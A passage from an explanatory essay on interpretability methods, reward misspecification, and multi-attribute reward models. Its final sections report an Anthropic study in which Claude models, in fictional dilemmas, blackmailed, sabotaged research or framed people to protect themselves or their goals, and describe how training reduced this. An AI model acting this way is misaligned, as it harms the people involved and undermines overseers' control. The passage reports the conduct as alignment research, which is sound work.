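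Both results affect anyone who has attached a value to a feature. If the larger dictionary has a separate feature for Einstein, a rule that rewards the "famous person" feature might miss him, but the breakdown translates the new feature back into the old terms. A feature that the smaller dictionary lacked is more like a new row in Lancaster's table, because the old values do not cover it.

Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders of the same size, trained on the same model and data, can learn different features when only their random starting points differ. In one case, two autoencoders with about 131,000 features each shared just 30% of them. This is a problem with the tool, and doesn't show that the network itself lacks stable features.

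### Back to the neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that researchers had given up on neurons too soon. He had helped produce the early evidence for superposition and now thinks it was misread. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in *MIT Technology Review*, he found that the neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape that both have. Earlier researchers had looked at the neuron's extension (the things it responded to) and missed its intension (the property those things shared).

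Cammarata attributes most of the other confusing neurons in that network to its design and to weak tools for studying it. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easily interpretable. With later improvements to the design, and no change in size or training data, he counts 99–100% of that layer's neurons as easily interpretable.

He also trained versions of the network that varied 300-fold in size. A small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular cars. If this holds generally, moving to a larger network is often a refinement in the sense used earlier, and values tied to the "car" neuron could carry over to the more specific neurons that replace it, though they still would not rank one kind of car above another.

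Cammarata's main figures for language models come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, so the auditors examined each sign separately. In roughly 90% of cases the neuron had one main function, in about 7% it had two related functions, and in 2–4% the auditors did not yet understand it. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI counted only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model as interpretable, by its most generous measure.

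The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Another neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain those letters. Whether each neuron has one job depends on how closely related its uses must be and how weak a response should count. Cammarata acknowledges this and treats the percentage as a rough guide.

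*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts, of Stanford University, considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimates that more than 99.99% of what goes on inside leading models is still not understood. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's don't strictly conflict, because someone can know what most parts of a machine respond to without knowing how it works.

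A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), provides more systematic evidence. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text to a few of its many groups of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in these groups to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a short description of what each neuron does. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text is an easy comparison. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from its description, which repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could undo.

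inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the first of these measurements on 23 open models. With the error allowed to rise by the same 2.9%, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest model and the largest, while the number needed for each token (a word or piece of a word) rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Each neuron might be easy to describe, but anyone who wanted to tie a value to everything that affects a single word would have a great many descriptions to combine.

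### What a neuron contributes

Most of these studies examine what makes a neuron fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) instead examines what a neuron adds to the model's output, and tests its interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct helps produce the word "John" in response to two questions that have little in common, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about who wrote the fourth Gospel.

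In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers of the model. Facts were more spread out, and making a model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons, though those neurons generally represented related concepts.

One advantage of neurons over the entries in a dictionary is that nobody has to choose how many there should be, because neurons are parts of the network. Neurons may also give equally compact descriptions, since Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that they describe a model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do.

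Some evidence suggests that neurons keep their roles when a model is trained further. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared models before and after fine-tuning (extra training for a particular purpose) and found that fine-tuning reused functions the neurons already had. They also used neurons to detect harmful text, which worked better than searching for keywords but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So a designer can find a usable feature for "harmful" without training one, but it may misclassify some text.

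In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) warns against the assumption, which many researchers make, that a concept corresponds to a direction in a network's internal space, that moving further in that direction gives more of the concept, and that adding two directions combines two concepts. If this assumption held, it would be easy to assign values to concepts by giving each direction a fixed weight, as in the simplest of Dietrich and List's separable rankings.

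John Hewitt trained a single steering vector, a list of numbers added to a model's internal state to change its behaviour, that made the model do a different task at each of four strengths. He also found two vectors that each produced one task but together produced an unrelated third. Hewitt searched for these vectors deliberately, so they don't show that ordinary concepts behave this way, and he accepts that steering along directions often works well. But they do show that increasing a vector's strength can produce a different behaviour rather than more of the same one. A system that pushed a valued feature far beyond its usual range could have the same problem.

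### An unfamiliar terrain

A reward can fail in a new situation even when its designers have good features. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, gives the example of a robot that must cross dirt and grass to reach a target. The designers never considered lava, so their reward gives it no penalty. If the robot is then sent somewhere with lava and takes the reward literally, it walks straight through it.

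Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the written reward as evidence of what the designers wanted. They assume that designers tend to choose a reward that leads to good behaviour in the training landscape. If w lists the true weights of the features and w̃ the weights that the designers wrote down, then

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β · w·φ(w̃)),

where φ(w̃) lists how much of each feature the robot would meet in training if it followed w̃, and β measures how reliably designers choose well. Bayes's rule then gives a probability for each possible w. No training route crosses lava, so the lava entry in φ(w̃) is always zero, and the written reward provides no evidence about lava's true weight. A robot that reasons this way remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

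The robot's choice then depends on its attitude to risk. Suppose each square subtracts 1 point, and the robot can take a short route of four squares, two of them lava, or a long route of nine ordinary squares. The robot thinks it equally likely that each lava square adds a further −10, 0 or +10 points. The long route scores −9 whatever lava is worth. The short route scores −24, −4 or 16, an average of −4, so a robot that maximizes its expected score still crosses the lava. A robot that compares worst cases takes the long route. In the paper's simulations, a robot that planned cautiously in roughly this way avoided lava much more often than one that took the reward literally.

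This caution also makes the robot avoid harmless or valuable things it has never seen. The robot can be cautious only if lava looks new to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested robots that received raw sensor readings instead of terrain labels, and this approach works when lava gives unusual readings. If the robot's features recorded lava as dirt, it would have no reason to hesitate.

### Reward models with separate attributes

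Developers of language models usually train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and then train the language model to score well on it. A standard reward model gives each answer one overall score. In 2024, Haoxiang Wang and colleagues built one that scores each answer on attributes such as correctness and verbosity, and then weights those scores according to the question. In Dietrich and List's terms, the context affects how much each property counts.

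Separate scores for qualities such as accuracy and length are easier to correct than a single overall score. If accurate answers in the training data were usually long, a single score may reward length, because the two qualities are hard to tell apart in that data. With separate scores, a developer can set the weight on length to zero. But if the accuracy score was learned from the same data, it may still reward length.

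Some tests favour dividing the reward into separate criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues trained language models on medical and scientific questions, with a checklist of criteria for each question. On a medical benchmark, these models did better than ones trained with a single overall rating. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), Pragya Srivastava and colleagues kept a single score but trained it on pairs of answers that differed in one relevant attribute and on pairs that differed only in irrelevant ways. Their reward models were more accurate than standard ones on a general benchmark.

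Neither result isolates the effect of using separate attributes when conditions change, because Gunjal and colleagues tested on new questions from a familiar field, and Srivastava and colleagues changed the training data but kept a single score. Reward models can be unreliable even under relabelling, the mildest kind of redescription. For *reWordBench* (2025), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues rewrote questions and answers in ways that should not affect which answer is better, such as paraphrasing them. Leading reward models became much less accurate, and some did worse than chance.

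### Teaching cases and teaching reasons

The most direct comparison between cases and reasons comes from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where it could protect itself or its goals by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over the three tests.

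They first trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well. They then produced new responses to the same kind of dilemma, using temporary instructions that made the AI more likely to discuss its ethics and values. They removed these instructions before training. Finally, they tried training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. The table shows the results.

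| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasoning | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | About 1% |

The AI behaved well in all the training dilemmas, so the fall from 15% to 3% must come from how it explained its behaviour, or from something else that the instructions changed. The explanations may matter because good behaviour alone fits many rules, such as "never blackmail an engineer" or "ignore the bait in stories like this". The reasons given for the behaviour favour some of these rules over others, much as the farmer's reasons favoured the ordinary list of weather properties over Miller's.

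The advice data are stronger evidence that the lesson carries over, because they differ more from the tests. In the advice data, someone else faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. The model trained on them also scored best overall on misbehaviour in a broader automated assessment, ahead of models trained on far more dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic trained on similar dilemmas, almost never used blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. This comparison is weaker evidence because the two models also differ in other ways.

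The quality of the reasoning seems to matter at least as much as its presence. Claude drafted each piece of advice and then rewrote it to match Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting step, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training, even though the answers were still advice about ethical dilemmas.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well. The stories described the characters' reasons as well as their actions, and were not about blackmail. Training on a large set of these documents and stories reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In another experiment, the benefits of such documents persisted through reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good responses. They think their earlier safety training had covered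 too few situations, and that in other situations Claude fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text about how AIs in stories behave.

In variants of a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the story had a different name. Kutasov and colleagues found a related gap in models trained on the constitution, which answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. Even Claude Opus 4.5 showed this gap.

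Success on these tests doesn't mean that such training usually carries over well. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, which also comes from Anthropic, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The best methods in *Teaching Claude Why* may be exceptions, or they may fail in some situations that the study didn't test. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out harmful behaviour in other scenarios and don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

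It is also unclear whether a model acts on the reasons it has learned to give. In the comparison of cases with reasons, "reasoning" meant the explanation written for the user, and the researchers had switched off the separate working a model can do before answering. Lindsey reports that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. A model might therefore give a good explanation while something else determines what it does, just as Schwarz's coffee drinker could be described as choosing by the colour of the cup.
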